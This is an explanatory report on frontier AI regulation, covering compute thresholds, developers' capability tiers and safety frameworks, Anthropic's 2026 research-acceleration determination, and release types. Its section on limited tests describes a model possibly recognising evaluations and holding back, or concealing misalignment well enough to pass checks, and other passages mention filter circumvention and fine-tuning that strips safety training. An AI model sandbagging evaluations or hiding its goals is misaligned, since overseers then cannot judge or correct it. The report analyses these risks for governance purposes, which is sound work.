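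The Center for Data Innovation was still citing Epoch's original projections in August 2026, but they are getting harder to check. Developers publish fewer details than they used to, so the known training runs may be a poor guide to the compute actually used. In July 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, hardly more than its estimate for Grok-3. But EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* gives about 10^27 for the leading models at the end of November.

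Even in the conservative scenario, a fixed compute threshold would cover dozens of models by 2030. A regulator could hire more staff or move the threshold. In Epoch's median scenario, only 11 notable models in 2030 are within a factor of ten of that year's largest training run, so a threshold set relative to the largest run would keep the category small. However, the rules would also stop applying to last year's models, as happens with relative definitions of "frontier".

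### From compute to risk

Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a sign of risk has three premises and a conclusion:

1. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data.
2. Lower loss makes a model more capable at real tasks.
3. More capable models create more risk.
4. Therefore, models with more training compute create more risk.

The first premise has the most support. Researchers have measured "scaling laws" that relate compute to loss over a wide range of model sizes. These laws summarise past results, though, and may not continue to hold.

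The second premise holds on average, but not for every task. Researchers have found tasks on which performance fell for a while as models grew. An ability can also seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, partly because people care about results such as a fully correct proof, and an almost correct proof scores nothing. It is therefore hard to tell from a model's loss whether it can find security flaws.

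Whether the third premise holds depends heavily on circumstances, because ability is only one factor in harm. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and the people who fix those flaws. Greater ability can also reduce some risks, because a more accurate model makes fewer harmful mistakes.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. If each of the three links in the chain were a correlation of 0.8, and compute affected risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A correlation of that size would help in deciding what to examine first, but it would be a poor basis for a ban.

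A fixed threshold also works only if a given amount of compute keeps producing about the same ability, an assumption the list leaves out. Recent evidence is mostly against this assumption.

### Getting more ability from less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that developers get from a given amount of compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that it improves by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. A level of capability that would have taken 10^26 operations to reach in late 2023 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 three years later at the slower rate, which is still above the EU's threshold. At the faster rate, it would take about 6.7 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the threshold.

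Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual progress, not evasion. Better methods also help the developers with the most compute, so their models may well stay ahead. This is a good defence of using compute to rank models of the same age, but not of a law that keeps its threshold at 10^26 for years.

Reinforcement learning has caused a faster change. It takes place after pre-training and rewards a model for good results, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on later training. Epoch estimates that the new methods, which teach models to reason at length, let developers cut pre-training compute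 roughly tenfold without losing performance.

In Epoch's illustration, the cost of pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while later training stays at $2 million, so the total falls by a factor of about nine. A developer that would once have needed 2 × 10^26 operations could then use about 2.2 × 10^25, well under the American threshold. Epoch stresses that the tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough figure that varies between benchmarks.

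This also undermines Heim and Koessler's 2024 recommendation that regulators count only pre-training compute, because later training usually added about 1% to the total and was tedious to measure. That was reasonable then, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) now uses pre-training compute as its example of "how a proxy can go wrong". Counting all training, as the EU does, deals with part of the problem but raises new questions, such as whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that generated its practice problems.

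GPT-5 may be an exception. Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute again, because later training was growing too fast to stay a small part of the total. The 10^27 figure for leading models in late 2026 fits that prediction. Compute is probably still a reasonable sign of which companies are at the frontier, even though the relation between compute and ability has changed.

Distillation is a harder objection to answer, because it doesn't depend on general progress. The student model's compute total leaves out the operations used to train the teacher. Heim and Koessler argue that developers can't evade a threshold by using less compute, since the model would be worse. That holds for a developer who starts from scratch with fixed methods. *Beyond Training* (2026) repeats Pistillo and Villalobos's list of ways to get frontier abilities with less training, including fine-tuning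 a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging an existing model. New York's law on frontier models explicitly covered distilled models until March 2026, when the legislature removed that provision to match California's wording.

The same list includes spending more compute when the model answers. A reasoning model can write out thousands of intermediate steps, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Its training compute is the same whether it spends a second or a day on a question. A developer can therefore make a model more capable after a regulator has classified it, without further training. *Beyond Training* concludes that training thresholds are a useful way to find models that may be dangerous, but do not govern what happens after training.

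Compute thresholds suit specialised models poorly for different reasons. According to Heim and Koessler, biological design tools take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. Data quality matters much more to what these tools can do, and there is little research on how their abilities scale. A threshold low enough to cover the dangerous ones would therefore also cover many university laboratories. By July 2024, one model's estimated training compute exceeded the 2023 order's separate threshold for biology models.

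A tier defined by training compute also includes models that probably don't belong in it. Epoch's 33 models include three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, although the compute estimates for these three are speculative. Video generators may cause harm through fake footage, but they are unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's main answer to these objections is that compute should be only an "initial filter". Exceeding the compute threshold would trigger a notification, basic precautions and closer testing, including tests for dangerous abilities. The test results would determine which safeguards the developer has to keep. More generally, they think a crude measure should trigger light duties that are easy to lift, while a more accurate measure can justify more burdensome ones. The EU similarly requires online platforms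 with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create, although the number of users doesn't show that a platform is harmful.

This works well when the compute threshold covers too many models. A video generator above the threshold, for example, would go through some tests, and its developer could then drop any precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

Using compute as a first filter doesn't solve under-inclusion, because models below the threshold never get the second test. DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth of the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, and it is a better model. A regulator that looked only at models above 10^25 operations would have examined GPT-4 and ignored V3. Regulators therefore need another way to cover models below the threshold, such as the European Commission's power to designate them. The American state laws have no such provision, since they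 don't count a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer as a frontier model.

The reply also fails if the filter becomes the final decision. This can happen because a law attaches expensive duties directly to crossing the threshold, because nobody has good enough tests for the second stage, or because too many models cross the threshold for the regulator to examine them all.

David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI, attacked a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP in November 2026. He argued that it was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller firms, while large companies could absorb the cost. The strength of this objection depends on what developers above the threshold must do. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million in computing time, which many start-ups can afford. If they only have to send a notice and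 run some standard tests, the burden is small. If they need annual audits and a team of compliance lawyers, Sacks has a strong case for a higher threshold.

### Other filters

Other measures could replace compute or be combined with it. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the state's definitions each year and to consider whether developers can tell in advance if a rule covers them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The table uses two of these tests and adds a third, how the measure relates to capability.

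| Filter | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Connection to ability | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Approximately | In principle, from chip use | Moderate | Capable models made cheaply |
| Training cost | Approximately | From accounts, if the rule says which costs count | Weaker, because prices change | The same models, and more of them as chips get cheaper |
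| Company revenue | Yes | From accounts | Weak | Rich companies with few sales |
| Number of users | No | For hosted models, but hardly for downloaded ones | Weak | Dangerous models with few users |
| Company's AI spending | Mostly | From accounts | Moderate | Small firms that adapt other companies' models |

A cost threshold is appealing because a company that spends $100 million on a model can afford safety tests. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations* assumes that the cost condition would have made no difference at first, because any run that large would cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would cost only $70 million, though they call the chip rental price they used optimistic. If their figure is right, the bill would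 not have covered runs between about 1.0 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

The gap would also have grown. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so $100 million would soon have paid for nearly 3 × 10^26 operations. More efficient algorithms also yield more capability per operation, so both trends raise the capability of the least capable model above the cost threshold. New York included a $100 million cost threshold in its own law and then dropped it.

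Revenue shows which developers can afford to comply with a duty, but it is a very poor measure of what their models can do. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to the bill that became SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The final law applies its strictest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue would be exempt from those duties, however capable its models were.

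The number of users is a better guide than compute to some harms. If a hundred million people rely on a model for medical advice, a small bias can hurt many of them. But the number is unknown until after release, and one user may be enough for a biological attack. Heim and Koessler would use the number of users alongside compute, to catch models that matter because they are popular.

Finally, a law could regulate companies instead of individual models. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill, HB 4668, that has no compute threshold and instead covers any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a regulator could get to know each of them.

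GPT-5 shows an advantage of basing a rule on a company's spending. Its final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks its whole development, including experiments, probably took more compute. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, not to training finished models or serving customers. A rule based on spending would have kept up with this growth, while one based on the final training run would have suggested a decline.

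Michigan's thresholds can miss small firms that work with capable models. A firm with twenty employees could download a strong open-weight model and fine-tune it on virology papers for a few thousand dollars without coming near the thresholds.

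## Tiers based on dangerous capabilities

A rule based on compute or spending misses a small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model on virology papers. Basing the rule on whether a model can help someone make a weapon would cover that firm, provided the test is good and someone runs it. Since 2023, the leading AI developers have built capability tiers on this principle in voluntary policies, which they write themselves and apply to their own models.

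### From a harm to a threshold

To set these tiers, a developer first identifies a catastrophe that its models might help cause. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the policies of six member companies and gives four criteria for including a risk: a frontier model must add something to what search engines and other tools already offer; the harm must be severe and widespread; there must be a credible path to it; and it must be able to happen too fast, or too irreversibly, for anyone to wait for warning signs. Each company covered at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; and AI that acts autonomously, including AI that automates AI research.

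For an attack with a known disease, analysts consult specialists, run exercises and work through what an attacker would have to do, looking for the step that stops most people now. If the obstacle is finding information, a model that answers textbook questions well is already a worry. If the obstacle is laboratory experience, the relevant ability is something like working out why an experiment failed. Meta's policy gave "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example of an enabling ability. The capability threshold then sets how much help is too much, and for whom.

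Companies test for dangerous capabilities with substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory problems or trials in which volunteers draft a plan with and without the model, because they can't ask amateurs to make a weapon. These tests are imperfect, and models improve between them, so developers usually set a warning level some way below the threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A model should therefore have reached the warning level at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would appear. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing couldn't support confident predictions about how large it should be.

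The last part is the safeguards, which the developer chooses before any model requires them. For biological weapons, they typically include filters on requests and answers, checks on customers who want the filters relaxed, and protection of the weights against theft. This "if-then" structure, as the Forum calls it, is attractive because a company can agree to expensive precautions while the danger is hypothetical and pay for them only when a model comes close to posing it.

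### Four schemes and their revisions

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which was both a class of model and a set of protections. The October 2024 revision used thresholds to describe abilities and "ASL" to refer only to protections. It also turned the threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive on its own into a "checkpoint" that just prompted more testing. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes and split its AI research threshold in two. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could release a model with ASL-2 protections if it was far enough from every threshold, or with ASL-3 protections if it had passed one.

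Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It uses safety levels only as a name for protections already in place. The bigger change was to Anthropic's commitments. Earlier versions required the company to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The latest version listed on Anthropic's policy page, which was updated on 2 December 2026, is 3.4, in effect since July.

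The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two tiers. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The 2023 draft also had Low and Medium tiers and covered persuasion. The revision dropped those tiers and persuasion, and concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself.

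Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, each with "early warning" tests meant to flag a model before it reaches that level. The February 2025 revision recommended how strongly to secure a model's weights at each level. The September 2025 revision added a level for harmful manipulation. It also extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

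The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable risk. Developers can release a model in the green zone as usual. In the yellow zone they should strengthen safeguards and control the release, and in the red zone they should suspend development, release or both.

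### The wording on biological weapons

| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Replaces the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningfully helps novices with basic relevant training to create known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carries out the whole process without people |
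| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | Early warning (yellow line) | Intolerable risk (red line) |

The American companies' lower thresholds look much alike, and a model that passed one by a wide margin would probably pass the others, but differences in wording matter for a model close to the threshold. For example, a model might help a novice produce a pathogen but be useless for spreading it. OpenAI's threshold is about creating the threat, so the model could be High. Anthropic's is about making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, so the same model might not meet it. Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm, and therefore partly on how many people would try to cause it.

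The higher thresholds differ more. Anthropic's has been quite specific since a revision in May 2026. It covers a team that has, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, but lacks specialists who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. The weapon it describes could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic's wording has no counterpart to OpenAI's second route to Critical, a model that does everything itself. A fully automated laboratory that made a known pathogen might be Critical for OpenAI but meet only the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds.

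### Crossed, or not ruled out?

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first Claude model placed in a higher tier, although Anthropic had not determined that it had passed the CBRN threshold. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In one trial, volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. The trial shows that the model helped with planning, but not that the volunteers could have carried out the plans.

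Two months later, OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It took the same approach to GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity in February 2026. Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the early warning for its CBRN threshold, but it did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold. The Shanghai laboratory tested a range of models in 2025 and found that none had crossed its yellow line for cyberattacks, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed the one for biology and chemistry.

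Anthropic handled the AI research threshold differently. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Because of this doubt, it had already promised a report on sabotage risk, part of what the higher tier required, for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

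By the time of Claude Mythos 5.1, later in 2026, Anthropic judged that a model met its threshold for known weapons. Earlier models had been placed in the higher tiers because their developers were unsure whether they had dangerous capabilities. Readers can't tell from the label "High" whether a model has a dangerous capability or its developer couldn't rule one out.

Acting on doubt is still sensible when the safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm, as with a filter that might needlessly inconvenience some biologists. But the label doesn't guarantee that the safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own models, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

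### Anthropic's November 2026 determination

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The announcement appeared in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The threshold matters because faster AI research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner.

There are two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, that automation be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

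Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple their compute and improve their methods threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of growth into one, which multiplies effective compute by 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling each researcher's output wouldn't necessarily be enough to achieve this.

The new rate also has to be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. A revision in July 2026 dealt with a case where progress meets the first condition but not the second. If progress would have slowed by half without AI, but AI tools have kept it steady, it is twice as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because a steady trend gives no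 particular reason to expect acceleration.

A dispute over how close Anthropic had come began with its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just under two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

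METR read the private version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the report's figures and thought the public version understated the speed-up. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. METR's case is therefore strongest on disclosure. "Less than a factor of 2" accurately describes 1.97, but few readers would guess from it that the company was almost at its own threshold.

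On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader assessment, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the line. The estimate supports her reading, but the range extends well below and above two.

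The public can't do much to narrow that range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic's account to investors changed over these two weeks. In the original filing of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In an amendment the next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on its overall pace of progress and the future models it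 expected, not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that no current model exceeded the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

The system card and the filing are compatible, since the card is about a single model and the filing is about a trend. It is also reasonable to let expectations count, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waited for proof would start its precautions late. But outsiders have to take a forecast largely on trust, whereas they can examine past results if they have the right access. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts about future models among the material that Anthropic kept it from publishing.

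The determination does not require a pause. The policy's plans for this stage include logging all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for threats from people or models, doing ambitious security research, and testing more systematically whether models are pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one planned measure on 6 October, before the announcement, by building an internal method of getting past its own filters that is at least as good as the combined efforts of outside bounty hunters. The stricter measures, such as a strong argument that even the most privileged insiders couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe, are recommendations for the industry. Anthropic has promised to delay development to meet them mainly if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if all the competitors with comparable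 models already have strong protections that it lacks.

Anthropic must get a full external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If a trend has crossed the threshold, it isn't clear that any particular model qualifies, so whether the duty applies may depend on how Anthropic interprets its own wording. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

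### Comparing tiers between companies

The Frontier Model Forum describes company policies as having two thresholds in sequence. The first concerns whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company released it without extra safeguards. The second concerns whether the remaining risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. "High" in OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons are both of the first kind, so it makes sense to compare them. But a reader can learn little from them about the second, because one company's filter might stop nearly every dangerous request while another's stops half, and both companies could truthfully report a model in the same tier.

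The companies also measure added risk from different baselines. Suppose a freely downloadable model already gives novices substantial help with a weapon, and a company develops another that is equally helpful. The new model could cross OpenAI's biology threshold, which uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's, which has used those of 2023. It would add nothing by Meta's test, which as of mid-2025 looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, didn't make possible. Microsoft and Amazon also compared models with what was currently available.

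A fixed baseline is easier to check, but it can penalise a company for abilities everyone already has. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If ten successive models each raise the chance of an attack by 5%, the chance ends up about 63% higher (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), although no single release looks serious. The duties attached to a tier can change too. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without comparable protection, provided the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI acknowledges it and stays more protective than the competitor. Google has written that its measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

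Experts from government, industry, academia and civil society considered a more ambitious solution at a meeting in Oxford. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue that tiers should reflect expected harm, which combines how likely each outcome is with how bad it would be. Such tiers would take account of attackers and safeguards as well as the model, and would let a government add up the risk from all companies. They prefer numerical estimates where possible, representative scenarios where not, and tiers based on the model's capabilities alone only as a last resort. Government AI institutes could supply information about attackers that companies don't have.

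Cybersecurity looks like the most promising place to start with harm-based tiers, because organisations already report attacks and minor harms will probably come before major ones. Biological weapons are much harder, because attacks are so rare that estimating their likelihood would be close to guesswork. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that some numbers would have unacceptably wide margins of error. Harm-based tiers are therefore least practical for biological weapons, the domain where the companies' current thresholds are most alike.

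Using a common evaluator may produce comparable results sooner than agreeing on a common set of tiers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An outsider who asks all four companies the same questions can compare them even if their policies use different words. For now, readers can reasonably use "High" and its equivalents to identify models that have raised a similar concern about biology, but these labels are a poor guide to which models are safer to release.

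### Self-set lines and limited tests

A company that sets its own threshold can also move it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold in an apparently harmless way, the laboratory would change the threshold or find another reason to ignore it. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. Anthropic's record gives him some support. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that a few employees able to steal the weights made little difference. The argument may be right, but it would have been more convincing had Anthropic made it well before the release.

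There is evidence on the other side. Anthropic's board has to approve each revision, and the company publishes it with a list of changes. Mowshowitz himself expects laboratories to treat a model as having crossed a line when it is obviously dangerous but technically below it, which is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI did with their first higher-tier models. Three weeks after announcing that it had met its research threshold, Anthropic had not changed the threshold's wording. Self-set lines have so far led companies to take real precautions, but they don't give anyone outside the company the power to object when it moves a line.

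Whoever sets the threshold, a low test score may mean only that the testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities. In a review of its first year, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, and it has since required testers to match the effort that an attacker would probably make. That standard is right but hard to meet on a product schedule. METR (2026) had ten working days of access for its check of Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

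A model might also recognise a test and hold back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and, separately, that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways it hasn't noticed. It bases the second argument partly on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes. These arguments lower the probability of the problem but can't rule it out, because a model good enough at concealment would pass those checks too.

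Saturation, where models do so well that a test no longer distinguishes between them, has already affected decisions. METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend in earlier models and partly on information Anthropic shared.

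When tests saturate, developers turn to less rigorous evidence, such as users' own reports. *wunan's Shortform*, a forum post about an Anthropic system card whose research tests were all close to saturation, notes that heavy users at the company reported a median doubling of their output. The poster suspected that the figure was inflated, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Harder tests would be better, but Kinniment and colleagues at METR report that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Without a usable test, developers lose the easiest way of showing that a model isn't dangerous, so more models are likely to enter the higher tiers because danger can't be ruled out, even if no test has shown it.

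## Release types, from internal use to public weights

A developer that can't rule out a danger can still limit who uses the model and what they do with it. How much control it has depends on the release type. If the model runs on its own servers, the developer can tighten a filter overnight or block a user who keeps asking about nerve agents, but it can't do either with a copy on someone else's computer.

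*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, contains the best-known scale of release types. It sorts generative AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels.

| Level | Example | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | Read whatever the developer chooses to publish | Monitor, change or shut down the model |
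| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 in 2019 | Use whatever has come out so far | Delay or cancel the remaining stages |
| Hosted | Midjourney | Type requests into a website or app | Log requests, change the model or its filters, block users, shut it down |
| Cloud or API | GPT-3 | Send requests from other software, and sometimes fine-tune the model | The same, and limit how fast each customer sends requests |
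| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | Run, copy and modify the weights | Publish a new version, but not monitor, change or withdraw existing copies |
| Fully open | EleutherAI's GPT-J | Also study the training data and code, and try to reproduce the model | The same as for a downloadable model |

At the closed end, the public may not know that a model exists. When a company announces one, it can pick flattering samples. Solaiman mentions image generators whose developers showed only animals or human silhouettes, so outsiders could learn very little about how the systems portray people.

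With both websites and APIs, the weights stay on the developer's servers, but an API lets customers build products on the model and lets researchers run thousands of tests. Outsiders can sometimes learn more this way than the developer intended. For example, the research group EleutherAI used its testing software to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API. Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable 5 users for 30 days so that it can investigate ways of getting past the filters, a policy it defends in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). People who run a downloaded model on their own machines don't have to share any data with the developer.

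In Solaiman's data, language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, and larger ones from big companies tended to be closed. That pattern has since weakened. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, and anyone can download it.

### What the scale mixes together

The six levels differ in several ways, so they don't form a single scale. The step from downloadable to fully open depends on which components the developer shares, while staged release is about timing. Solaiman treats who gets access separately, since a developer can restrict a website, an API or a download to selected people. She considers such "gating" unreliable for downloads, because researchers who have the files can pass them to colleagues without access.

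The scale doesn't account for terms of use. Solaiman places the language model BLOOM at the fully open end, while Bengio and colleagues place it one step lower because its licence restricts how people may use it. Both placements are reasonable, and much of the dispute over the term "open source" is also about whether such restrictions matter. Bengio and colleagues list seven options, separating APIs that allow fine-tuning from those that don't. They leave out staged release, which makes sense because a staged release moves a model along the scale over time.

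OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest, and used the intervals to study possible harms with outside partners. Halfway through, people could download the smaller versions while the largest was still unavailable to the public, so "GPT-2" was at two release levels at once. OpenAI could have cancelled the largest version's release if the smaller ones had caused serious trouble, but it couldn't have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

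In 2022, Stability AI also planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, hosting the model first and publishing the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. Stable Diffusion was still officially a hosted model, but anyone who found the files could run it. Because the company already planned to publish the weights, the leak mainly took away time that the hosted stage was meant to provide for finding problems. A release type describes the access a developer decided to give, so it stops being accurate if the developer's security fails.

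A complete description of a release therefore has to cover its components, recipients, timing and terms. Shorter lists, such as the four release types in the Partnership on AI's 2023 guidance, are easier to use but leave out some of these details.

### Structured access

In 2022 Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, proposed "structured access" as an alternative to both publishing a model and withholding it. The developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through an interface. The interface needs to restrict what people do with the model, for example by refusing certain requests. It also needs to stop them from copying or altering the model, because a person with their own copy could ignore every other restriction.

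Developers usually provide structured access through an API. Solaiman considers an API well suited to this because researchers can study the model, the developer can track what they do, and users are unlikely to end up with a modified version. The developer can also give users different levels of access. Most customers might only send requests, while a vetted auditor might also see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.

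Structured access has two main weaknesses. First, it limits research, because the developer chooses who may study its product and how closely, and some research, such as work on a model's internal mechanisms, often requires the weights. Second, customers can do more through the interface than the developer intended. For example, fine-tuning through an API can override a closed model's safety training, even when the customer has no bad intentions.

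### Availability and access

Publishing weights doesn't mean that many people can use them. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between whether a component is available and whether people can actually do anything with it. They divide the second question into three parts:

- **Resourcing** is the hardware and money needed to run or adapt the model.
- **Technical usability** covers the interface, the API, the licence, the options for fine-tuning and the skill that all of these demand.
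- **Utility** is whether the model suits a particular user's needs, such as their language, the length of their documents or their need to process images.

One example compares the two open-weight and two closed models that scored highest on a Stanford leaderboard in early 2025, with GPT-4 in place of a newer OpenAI model.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
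| Weights | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Chips needed to run it | 12 Nvidia H100s, about $300,000 | 8 Nvidia H200s, about $256,000 | OpenAI provides them | Anthropic provides them |
| API price per million tokens of output | $16 | $1.10 | $30 | $15 |
| Can users fine-tune it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts images | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Longest input, in tokens | 128,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |

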